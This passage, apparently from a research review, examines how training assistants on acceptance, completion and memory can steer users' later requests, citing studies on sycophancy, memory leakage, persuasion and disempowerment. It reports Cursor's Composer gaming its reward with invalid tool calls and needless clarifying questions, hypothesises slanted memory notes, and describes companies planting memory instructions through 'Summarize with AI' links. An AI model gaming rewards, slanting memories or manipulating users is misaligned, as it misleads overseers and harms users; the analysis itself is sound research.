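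Code completion is also an unusually good setting for learning from acceptance, because programmers can read the whole suggestion before accepting it. Someone who agrees to a proposed task has often seen only a one-line description of it.

### What acceptance favours

Suppose Owen's agent can include one proposal in his morning summary. He would accept a reminder to pay the rent 90% of the time, but it is worth £1 to him on average because he rarely forgets. He would accept a check of his lease 40% of the time, because it sounds tedious, and each check would save him £200 on average. Under Cursor's simplified reward, proposing the reminder earns the agent 0.65 on average and proposing the lease check earns it 0.15. If Owen's chance of accepting the check fell to 20%, proposing it would earn the agent less than saying nothing, however much money the check would save him.

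These numbers are invented, and the preference for proposals that are easy to accept is inferred from the reward. Cursor's results are consistent with that inference. Its model learned to withhold suggestions that people were likely to reject, but Cursor did not report whether any of those suggestions would have been valuable.

Timing also affects acceptance. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 students and professionals to imagine themselves as the user in scenarios. They were willing to accept correct help only 27% of the time when it competed with their current work, for example by using computing power they needed, but would accept help that needed correcting 98% of the time when the agent worked overnight. This is good evidence that people want well-timed proposals, and an agent trained on acceptance could learn to wait. The same training could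 also teach it to ask when people are too tired or distracted to think before agreeing, although no experiment described here has tested this.

An agent can also get more proposals accepted by changing the user, for instance by making Owen more anxious about his housing so that he agrees to more searches. Like other influence on later requests, this benefits the agent only if developers count those later acceptances when they train it or choose between versions of it.

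### What completion favours

An agent that proposes its own tasks can choose easy ones. If training rewards only finished tasks, the agent earns more reward by proposing tasks it can finish. Suppose it can always deliver a rent reminder but completes the lease check only half the time. With the acceptance rates above, a reminder has a 90% chance of becoming a completed task, and the lease check has a 20% chance. This too is a deduction, but Cursor has observed a related behaviour in a deployed agent.

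*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Composer found two ways to avoid low scores. One was to make invalid tool calls, meaning malformed commands to read a file or run a program, on tasks it was likely to fail. The training process initially discarded any example containing such a call, so those failures never counted. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

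The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are often the right response to an unclear request, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them. Cursor noticed the problem while monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

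This comes close to a deployed product steering its users. Each unnecessary question prompted the user to write another message, and training had made the agent ask more of them because asking protected its score. But Cursor reported only how often the agent made edits, so it isn't clear whether users also began to ask for different or easier things.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulations, because people who need to finish their work are less forgiving. This is reasonable for failures that users notice, but real users offer less protection against an agent that diverts them to an easier task and leaves them satisfied. In live tests of an earlier version, training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%, and 2.3% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code. Fewer complaints probably mean better work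 in most cases, but they could also mean that some users gave up on their requests.

### Simulated users with fixed preferences

Sun and colleagues sum three rewards, one for task completion and two others. They use "proactivity" to mean asking useful questions during a task, so their agent doesn't propose tasks of its own.

| Part of the reward | What adds to it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
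| Task | Completing the task correctly | Nothing |
| Questions | 0.05 if all questions are easy to answer | 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, 0.5 for each that would require extra work from the user |
| Preferences | 0.05 for fully following the user's preference | An amount for each violation that depends on the preference |

The training method then limits the total to between 0 and 1, so a single demanding question can halve a successful agent's reward but can't lower the reward of an agent that has already scored 0.

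GPT-5-Nano simulated the users. It had the precise version of each request, which the agent couldn't see, and one of 20 preferences about how the agent should communicate, such as asking all its questions at the start. The researchers used 12 preferences in training and kept 8 for testing. On the code-finding task with vague requests, the scores out of 100 were as follows.

| Training | Task | Questions | Preferences |
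|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

When trained with the task reward alone, the agent improved at the task but followed user preferences less often. In one case, its compliance with a request for answers in a particular data format fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. Adding the two extra rewards prevented this decline and barely affected the task score. An agent trained only on task completion can evidently learn to ignore user preferences that the completion score doesn't measure.

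The task score is a form of first-instruction scoring, because it always refers to the original precise request. In theory, such scoring can reward an agent for stopping people from changing their minds. But the simulated user's goal and preferences never change, so the agent had nothing to gain by trying to influence them. Because the experiment was designed this way, it doesn't show how the agent would treat people whose wishes can change.

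An agent could still earn reward through framing, because the simulator determines how much effort each question requires and a language model judges compliance with 14 of the 20 preferences. The agent could learn to make a demanding question sound easy, or to describe its work in wording that leads the judge to mark it compliant. This is also a deduction, and Sun and colleagues report no such case. When they replaced GPT-5-Nano with GPT-5 as the simulated user, the score for questions rose to 89.5 and the score for preferences fell to 83.3. These results suggest that the agent had learned more than how to get high scores from one model.

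Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried the agent. They gave it an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and in 79% of cases people thought the number was about right. But some people complained that the questions were excessive or generic, and the agent asked more demanding questions than the other two models did. It had learned to avoid questions that simulated users found demanding, but real people did not always find the same questions easy.

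### Measuring trust separately from capability

An agent can propose useful work, do it well and still go further than its user wanted. Oh and colleagues built a simulation that measures this overreach separately from the usefulness and quality of the work. It has ten scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days, and three versions of each user with different rules about what needs approval. An agent can prepare material in the background, suggest an action to the user or carry it out itself.

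*Task capability* measures whether the agent identified the user's needs and did the work properly. *Depth agreement* is the share of tasks in which the agent took the level of initiative the user wanted. For *judged trust*, two language models read the interaction and rate the agent from 1 to 5 on how understandable, competent and reliable it seems, how attached the user would feel to it, and how much faith they would have in it in new situations.

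Across 23 combinations of models and agent software, model judges' trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.72 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, although it took the right level of initiative in only 52% of tasks. Oh and colleagues conclude that model judges confuse trust with capability.

Some correlation is reasonable, because competence and reliability are part of trust, and the tests included models of very different abilities. Comparing the judges with people gives stronger evidence. The 30 participants in the timing study also read records of four agents over a simulated week in which every task turned out correctly. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's rules began to ignore them, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent began to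 respect them again. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and recovered to only 3.43 after a single lapse, even though participants rated the agent's latest action as highly appropriate (4.71).

Participants objected more to an agent that acted without permission than to one that asked unnecessarily. In 68% of comparisons where the user had required approval, participants chose an agent that asked first but did incomplete work over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, they chose an agent that went ahead as instructed but did incomplete work over one that asked unnecessarily but did complete work in only 15% of comparisons. Participants were reacting to written scenarios, and people might respond differently to an agent they had used for months.

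A developer who used model judges' trust ratings as a reward would probably reward capability a second time and put little pressure on the agent to respect its user's limits. Accepted proposals are no substitute for permission either. Tang and colleagues recommend keeping a separate record of what the user has authorised, which only explicit and verified consent can change. If Owen agrees to one search for flats, the agent should not assume it may book viewings.

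### Rewards that don't depend on a yes

Researchers have also trained agents to take the initiative without checking whether anyone accepts each step. Levy and colleagues reward an agent's questions for the information they lead to. They stop a recorded run at one point, try eight alternative questions and let the agent continue after each. They usually prefer the question that leads to all the necessary evidence soonest. On a set of problems that require several searches in sequence, the trained model found 89.5% of the necessary evidence, while the untrained model found 78.3% with the same number of questions. Without further training, the trained model also more than doubled the success rate of a simulated customer-service agent for a shop.

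Human raters agreed 88% of the time on whether a question addressed an unstated need, but only 68% of the time on which of two questions was better. People's immediate preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which question will help most. However, the method requires training tasks for which researchers already know what information is necessary, and they don't know this for a decision like whether Owen should move.

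*Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used experts' behaviour instead. The researchers trained an assistant for Alibaba that asks about symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. A question earned 1 point if it sought information that a human pharmacist later obtained in the same conversation, 0.5 if it was relevant but less precise, and 0 otherwise. These points counted only if the assistant was right to continue the conversation. The researchers tried to exclude information that pharmacists ask almost everyone for, such as whether a patient is pregnant, because the assistant could have earned points by asking for it every time.

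In tests on recorded conversations, the smaller of two models went from asking precisely targeted questions 13% of the time to 41%, and from stopping at the right time in 16% of cases to 93%. This reward doesn't depend on pleasing the customer, but the assistant may also learn the pharmacists' bad habits.

After Alibaba deployed the larger model, conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in earlier records from a human-staffed service. More customers may have found the right medicine, or more may have bought something they didn't need. The training reward did not include purchases, but if Alibaba chose later versions by their purchase rate, it could still favour an assistant that persuades people to buy.

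## How does memory carry an assistant's influence into later requests?

A stored note can affect an assistant's replies for months even if the user never sees it, whereas a proposed task can influence a user only when they see it. Writing a note is therefore an action with later consequences, like a reply, and researchers who train models to manage memory treat it that way. In *Mem-α* (2025), for example, the model's actions are inserting, updating and deleting memory entries.

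*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with memory as a loop:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The retrieval function R finds the parts of the memory Mₜ that are relevant to the new input xₜ. The policy π uses these, along with the input and the current goal gₜ, to choose an action aₜ. The update rule U then produces the next memory from the current memory, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ and any reward rₜ. Because the agent's decisions change the memory that its later decisions draw on, one bad entry can cause errors for a long time.

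Memory affects Owen's requests in at least two steps. A note about his rent, written after Monday's conversation, changes what the assistant shows him on Tuesday, and that changes what he asks for. Per-request credit would give the assistant no reward for the note, whether it was useful or slanted, because all of its effects come later. To train a model to take good notes, a developer must therefore either use some cross-session credit or judge the notes directly.

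### Who writes the notes?

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people, who had obtained their data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and donated it. ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that", in the preceding message. The researchers identified requests by searching for keywords, so they would have missed one phrased as "from now on, write in British English".

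Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same figure in a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, which examined 7,051 entries from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also searched for misspelled commands and for phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and found no command before 95.4% of the entries.

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older "saved memories" feature. OpenAI says the feature saves a note only on a strong cue, but the cue was evidently seldom a request to save something, so Owen's remark about his rent might have been enough after all. OpenAI's stated rules allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked.

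Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of entries, using the GDPR's definition, which is broad enough to include a person's name. The *Columbia Journalism Review* called this sensitive data in *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), but the GDPR's stricter category, which covers matters such as health and religion, applied to 7% of entries. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

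They also found that about half of the memory entries (52%) described the user's state of mind, and nearly three quarters of those recorded something the user wanted. An assistant needs this information to be helpful, but it is also the most useful kind for predicting or changing what someone asks for next.

GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries repeated or paraphrased the user's own words, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. In one weakly supported case, a person asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the person could have been making a playlist for a friend.

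### Notes that act as standing instructions

Suppose Owen asks for the cheapest van he can hire for a day, and the assistant stores "Always chooses the cheapest option." A month later he asks it to arrange home insurance. The assistant treats its note as an instruction and picks the cheapest policy, which has the least cover, even though Owen never asked for that.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent chooses settings for a professional task while its memory contains unrelated facts about the user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The agent might check the data with the "quick" setting when the job needs the "comprehensive" one. The researchers counted how many of the important settings were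 worse than those the same model chose without any memories.

When memories expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift, 38% to 83% of these settings became worse, depending on which of eight models was tested. With neutral memories of similar length, only 5% to 12% became worse, so the content of the memories caused most of the change.

These are worst-case figures. An automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the results show that models are susceptible but don't measure how often real users encounter such errors. Some of the effect came from shared wording. When the researchers gave each scenario memories written for a different one, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%.

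Dabas and colleagues also examined the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to see why this happened. Memories of a trait shifted the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to act on that trait. When the researchers pushed the activations the opposite way, 49 of 66 wrong settings returned to their correct values. This is good evidence that at least this model processes a remark about someone's private life much like a command.

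The way software stores memories can make this worse. Dabas and colleagues tested three widely used memory systems and found that they often dropped the context of a preference and kept it as a general rule. A remark about cheap holidays could then apply to everything. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) address this in *HabitusMem* by training a model to store each claim with its evidence, its scope and whether it still holds. An order for oat milk marked "this delivery only" would then not affect the next order.

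Tool drift changes how an agent carries out a request. It affects later requests only indirectly, when the user builds on the result. If Owen's basement floods and his policy doesn't cover it, he will make requests he would not otherwise have made.

### Profiles that change what the assistant offers

Memory has a more direct effect on requests when it determines which options the user sees. Lu, Guo and colleagues describe a user who has repeatedly rejected one brand of wine and now asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents given only fragments of the user's history ordered the wrong wine or none, while an agent given a summary of the user's tastes ordered a suitable mid-priced red. Here memory narrowed the options in a way the user would surely welcome.

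Memory can also narrow later requests where the user has expressed no preference. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The researchers then asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, with and without the student's conversations in the context. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. But the more accurately a model had inferred a student's politics, the more closely its policies matched them, by up to half a point on a four-point scale. A student who sees only policies that match their politics will probably ask about those.

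*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) measures how often models use memories where they don't belong. It has 200 cases of this "cross-domain leakage", 200 of sycophancy and 100 in which the model should use a memory. Each case pairs a question with 4 to 16 stored facts, and another model scores the replies from 1 to 5. In the leakage and sycophancy cases, the tested model answers each question three times and fails if any reply scores 3 or more.

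The median failure rate for leakage across 18 models was 53%. Like the tool-drift scenarios, these cases came from an automated search for combinations that made models fail, so the rate doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. People checked every case for realism, though, and swapping in memories from other cases cut the failures by a factor of 2 to 12. GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the leakage cases and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 failed 91%, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce leakage. All of these models now have stronger successors.

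Reducing leakage can make memory less useful. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose wording closely matched the question, the strictest setting cut average leakage from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using a separate model to select the relevant memories raised those failures less, from 19% to 27%, but reduced leakage only to 31%.

### Records of past agreement

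Suppose Owen taps the button about cheaper flats, and the assistant stores the note "Has decided to move." In April he asks whether moving is really a good idea. Because the note is in its context, the assistant treats the question as settled and helps him plan the move, even though Owen had only tapped a suggestion and the idea came from the assistant.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests models on this kind of case, in which a belief, preference or decision stored earlier wrongly guides a new task. The model may be agreeing with something the user said months ago and no longer believes, whereas in ordinary sycophancy it agrees with what the user has just said.

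Jain and colleagues measured how much a user's history increases a model's agreement with that user. They asked five models for advice on ten disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong. The researchers compared the replies models gave when they had no history, two weeks of a student's conversations, or a short profile extracted from those conversations.

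| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with past conversations | Change with a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

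Four of the five models therefore became more agreeable with some form of history, and the profile had the largest effect in three of them. Its much larger effect is surprising because it contained less information than the conversations. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may have mattered more than the profile itself. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

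Extracting notes may also strengthen the effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used memory systems with models that read the earlier chat itself, in simulated conversations where the user had expressed a misconception. The memory systems made the models more sycophantic, and the extraction step was a substantial cause. One plausible reason is that extraction keeps the user's opinion but drops the surrounding discussion, including any doubts.

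The sycophancy cases in PersistBench asked questions with objective answers, but the memories contained a belief or self-image that the answer should have challenged. Failure rates were even higher on these cases, with a median of almost 98%. GPT-5.2 did best and still failed 59% of them. Failures fell substantially when memory was disabled.

These experiments all measured whether the model agreed with the user, not whether the user then became more likely to accept the model's next suggestion. That effect seems plausible for Owen, who would hear in April that his decision was a good one, but it needs its own evidence.

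### Training a model to write memories

Researchers now train models to decide what to store, and most of them do it with a form of cross-session credit. *Learning to Remember* (2026) has a model write notes during some sessions and answer questions from them in others. The reward for a note-writing session is

R = 0.5 · v + (1/M) Σⱼ rⱼ

where v measures whether the model's memory commands were valid and rⱼ is the score on the j-th of M later questions. The second term rewards the model for what happens in later sessions.

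This gives the model no incentive to change requests, because the researchers choose the questions and no note can alter them. Like a robot with a fixed goal, the model does best by writing accurate notes on whatever the questions are likely to cover.

The incentives would be different for an assistant trained on live conversations. Suppose it can store one of two notes about Owen, the accurate "Landlord is raising the rent in March" or the slanted "Looking for a cheaper flat." The slanted note leads to so many suggestions about flats that the chance of Owen returning to the negotiation drops from 0.8 to 0.3, as it did with the pushy closing. With the same success rates as before, the accurate note scores 0.58 under current-instruction scoring and the slanted one scores 0.78. The pushy closing lost 0.02 because it irritated Owen, but he never sees the note, so there is no such penalty. If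 the reward were instead based on a fixed question, such as what Owen said about his landlord, the accurate note would score much higher.

Other researchers reward the model sooner after it writes a note. *MemBuilder* (2026) tests the memory with artificial questions after every session, arguing that a single reward after dozens of sessions gives a model too little information about which notes helped. *DeltaMem* (2026) scores each update to the memory directly, without waiting for a later task. Both changes have a practical purpose, but they also give a model less opportunity to earn reward by influencing a user.

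In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), eight copies of the model each update the same memory. The copy that scores best on the test questions passes its version to the next stage, and that version becomes part of the model's later input. The model therefore learns in conditions that its own notes helped to create, which is part of the loop between an assistant's memory and later requests. To complete the loop, the test questions, which the researchers still supply, would have to be replaced with whatever real users ask next.

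### Training a model to use memories

A model with memories must also learn when to mention them. Dabas and colleagues suspect that developers reward personalisation heavily in training and seldom penalise it when it is out of place. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) supports the idea that standard methods favour personalisation too much.

The researchers asked people to compare two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both, one with relevant memories about the person and one without. After removing unreliable answers, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the reply with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42%. When the researchers instructed the model to use memories wherever it could, the share preferring the reply without them rose to 49%. The researchers had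 selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these percentages don't describe typical replies.

Automatic judges chose replies with memories much more often than people did. In comparisons with a clear preference, people chose the reply with memories 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for a standard reward model. Training an assistant with either judge would teach it to mention people's personal details more often than they like.

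The researchers therefore built a reward model from people's own choices. Another model compares the two replies on 12 features, x, and the reward model estimates the probability that the person prefers the one with memories as

p = sigmoid(b + w · x)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. It predicted 73% of clear preferences correctly, compared with 60% for the best automatic judge. People tended to prefer the reply with memories when the memories were relevant and justified what it assumed about them. But the two largest weights were for having more headings and being longer.

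This data gives no direct reward for changing a later request, because people judged a single reply and nobody recorded what they asked next. The reward also penalises unwarranted assumptions about the user, which should discourage some unwelcome suggestions. But like per-request credit, it would favour a suggestion that people enjoy reading even if it diverts them from what they had planned.

Letting the same assistant write the memories adds a further risk. The reward model treats an assumption as justified when the stored notes support it. Once the assistant has noted that Owen has decided to move, a reply that assumes the move looks well founded, even though the note came from a button the assistant offered. With cross-session credit, training could favour notes that make later suggestions look justified. Participants in the study could correct their profiles before the comparison, but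 few users are likely to correct notes they never requested. This risk is a deduction from how the reward works, because the researchers have tested their model only on recorded comparisons and have not yet used it to train an assistant.

### Notes planted by outsiders

People other than the user and the developer can also write to an assistant's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a ready-made message containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 such messages from 31 companies in 14 industries. It did not measure how many of these attempts succeeded, but found that some methods that had worked earlier no longer did.

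This shows that businesses already expect a single sentence in memory to influence what people later buy or read. It isn't steering, though, because the companies benefit and the assistant's training reward isn't involved.

### Have models learned to write memories that shape requests?

The experiments show that memory changes what models do, sometimes a great deal. There appears to be no published evidence that a model has learned to write memories in order to change what its user asks for, but researchers have hardly looked for it. In PersistBench and the tool-drift tests, the test designers supplied the memories and the models only read them. Dash and colleagues, and also Zaman and Hoque, studied notes that a deployed assistant had written, but they did not examine how people's requests changed afterwards.

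In the closest result, from Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful habits in users whose "AI Memory" notes made them look gullible. The researchers had written those notes. If the model had written them itself, and training had rewarded it for high ratings in later conversations, it might also have learned to record whatever made a user easier to influence. Nobody seems to have run that experiment.

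## What does a long relationship with an assistant do to a person's requests?

A person who uses an assistant for months changes too, whatever the assistant has stored about them. By the summer, Owen may believe things about renting that he didn't believe in March, rely on the assistant for emails he used to write alone, and spend more time with it. We can't infer what he asks for from these changes. He could trust the assistant completely and still bring it the same household budget every month, or use it less and ask for quite different things. Researchers have measured beliefs, reliance and time spent in large studies, but they have rarely compared a person's earlier and later requests.

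### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Some of the best evidence about reliance comes from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

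A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation could disempower someone. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates potential for harm even if the doctor behaves well.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard when there are only four levels.

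| Pattern | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

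Signs of actual harm included users acting on a false belief and expressing regret. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice seldom return to the same conversation to say so. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

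Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or society, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Potential was also more common when users treated the assistant as an authority, were attached to it, depended on it or were in a vulnerable state. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

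Action distortion is the pattern most closely related to requests. Some users asked what to say to a romantic interest, appeared to send the assistant's text almost unchanged, and came back for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Questions from the most dependent users included whether to shower or eat first. Asking an assistant what to say hands over a decision that people keep when they only ask it to shorten a message. If long use moved people from asking for edits to asking what to say, that would be an important change.

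Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether a long relationship with an assistant changes a person's requests, because they examined each conversation in isolation. In most conversations with action distortion, it stayed stable throughout, so many users were probably asking for decisions from early on. They may have picked up the habit in previous conversations or always liked being told what to do. Reality distortion more often escalated, as users built on each belief the assistant confirmed.

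The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but was spread over several months. Different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. That willingness would be an effect of long use, but the researchers did not follow individuals over time.

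### Do ratings and preference models favour disempowering replies?

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. This was true of all three patterns and of conversations in which the user had evidently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but that is almost true by definition, because regret was one of the signs. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive answer.

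Sharma and colleagues tested whether a *preference model*, a reward model trained on people's preferences, favours disempowering replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the user invites such a reply, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 prompts most likely to draw one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering.

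The researchers used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. Selection gets stronger as N grows. For comparison, they included one artificial preference model that always picks a disempowering reply if it can and another that always avoids one. If a share p of the replies to a prompt is disempowering, the share after selection is

1 − (1 − p)^N with the first, and p^N with the second

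For example, when p is one half and N is 4, these are 94% and 6%. With the standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the share changed very little as N increased.

This result is better than users' ratings alone would suggest. Training directly on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update, might well favour disempowering replies more. But a preference model that is neutral on average doesn't protect users, and it may still favour such replies to some prompts while rejecting them for others. The judge was also inconsistent, sometimes giving the same advice a different verdict depending on whether the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best".

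The test also covered only one reply at a time. Choosing between versions based on user retention could still favour directive replies, because people who let the assistant make one decision may come back for the next.

### Changes in belief after one conversation

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant with a hidden aim can change what people believe. Each of 1,035 adults in Britain and the United States chose an everyday question, for example about money, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

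In some groups, the model had hidden instructions to pursue a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it or steering them towards sponsored products. In others, the hidden aim was beneficial, such as encouraging people to seek support offline. Control groups talked to a model with no hidden aim. The researchers also varied whether the model received a profile of the participant's demographics, values and personality.

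| Hidden aim | Average shift without a profile | Average shift with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Beneficial | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |
| None | 3.5 points | −0.5 points |

Beliefs clearly moved in the intended direction only when the aim was harmful. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with many of the beneficial statements, so they could not agree much more. If so, the gap may be due more to people's starting beliefs than to harmful persuasion being especially effective.

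Personalisation made no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring about profiles, but months of conversation contain much more than a questionnaire and might reveal which arguments had worked on a person before. Memory can make a model agree with its user more, but this experiment doesn't show whether it also makes the model more persuasive.

Four models then predicted each participant's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the models were moderately good at predicting who would be persuaded. The average shift was 3.3 points. GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.1 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B 6.1. These results only partly support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models underestimate the size of the shifts. Adding the participants' profiles clearly improved only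 DeepSeek's predictions.

The researchers wrote the hidden aims into the model's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce them. It also didn't record later requests, so it doesn't show whether someone who comes to believe that a paid budgeting app is worth the money would ask for help choosing one or never mention it again.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues came closer to measuring users' requests. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models endorsed the user's actions in 51% of cases where a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

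They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsement felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, a warmer tone didn't change the effect on people's judgement, and neither did whether they were told the advice came from an AI or a person.

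Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had talked to a disapproving model, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to an endorsing one. Someone who leaves out an apology would presumably also ask an assistant to draft a message without one. The earlier experiment with validation-seekers left this possibility open, and these messages make it more plausible, though the analysis was exploratory.

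Participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the comparison has no neutral group. Some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite. "Dependence" in the title is also a strong word for a stated intention to return after one conversation. A longer study would be needed to show whether people do return, and whether they bring the same kinds of questions.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

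*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

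Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. Neither an engaging voice nor a month of personal conversations made people measurably more dependent than the alternatives did. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. Lonely people may also turn to a chatbot more often. The four outcomes don't include what people asked for, but the researchers have the messages. They could in principle compare requests from the first and last weeks, at least in the open-ended groups, where participants chose their own topics.

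### What companion apps say when users leave

The time people spend with an assistant is easier to influence than their dependence on it, at least for a few minutes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines apps that offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Users said goodbye before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones, which gives an app a chance to respond before they go.

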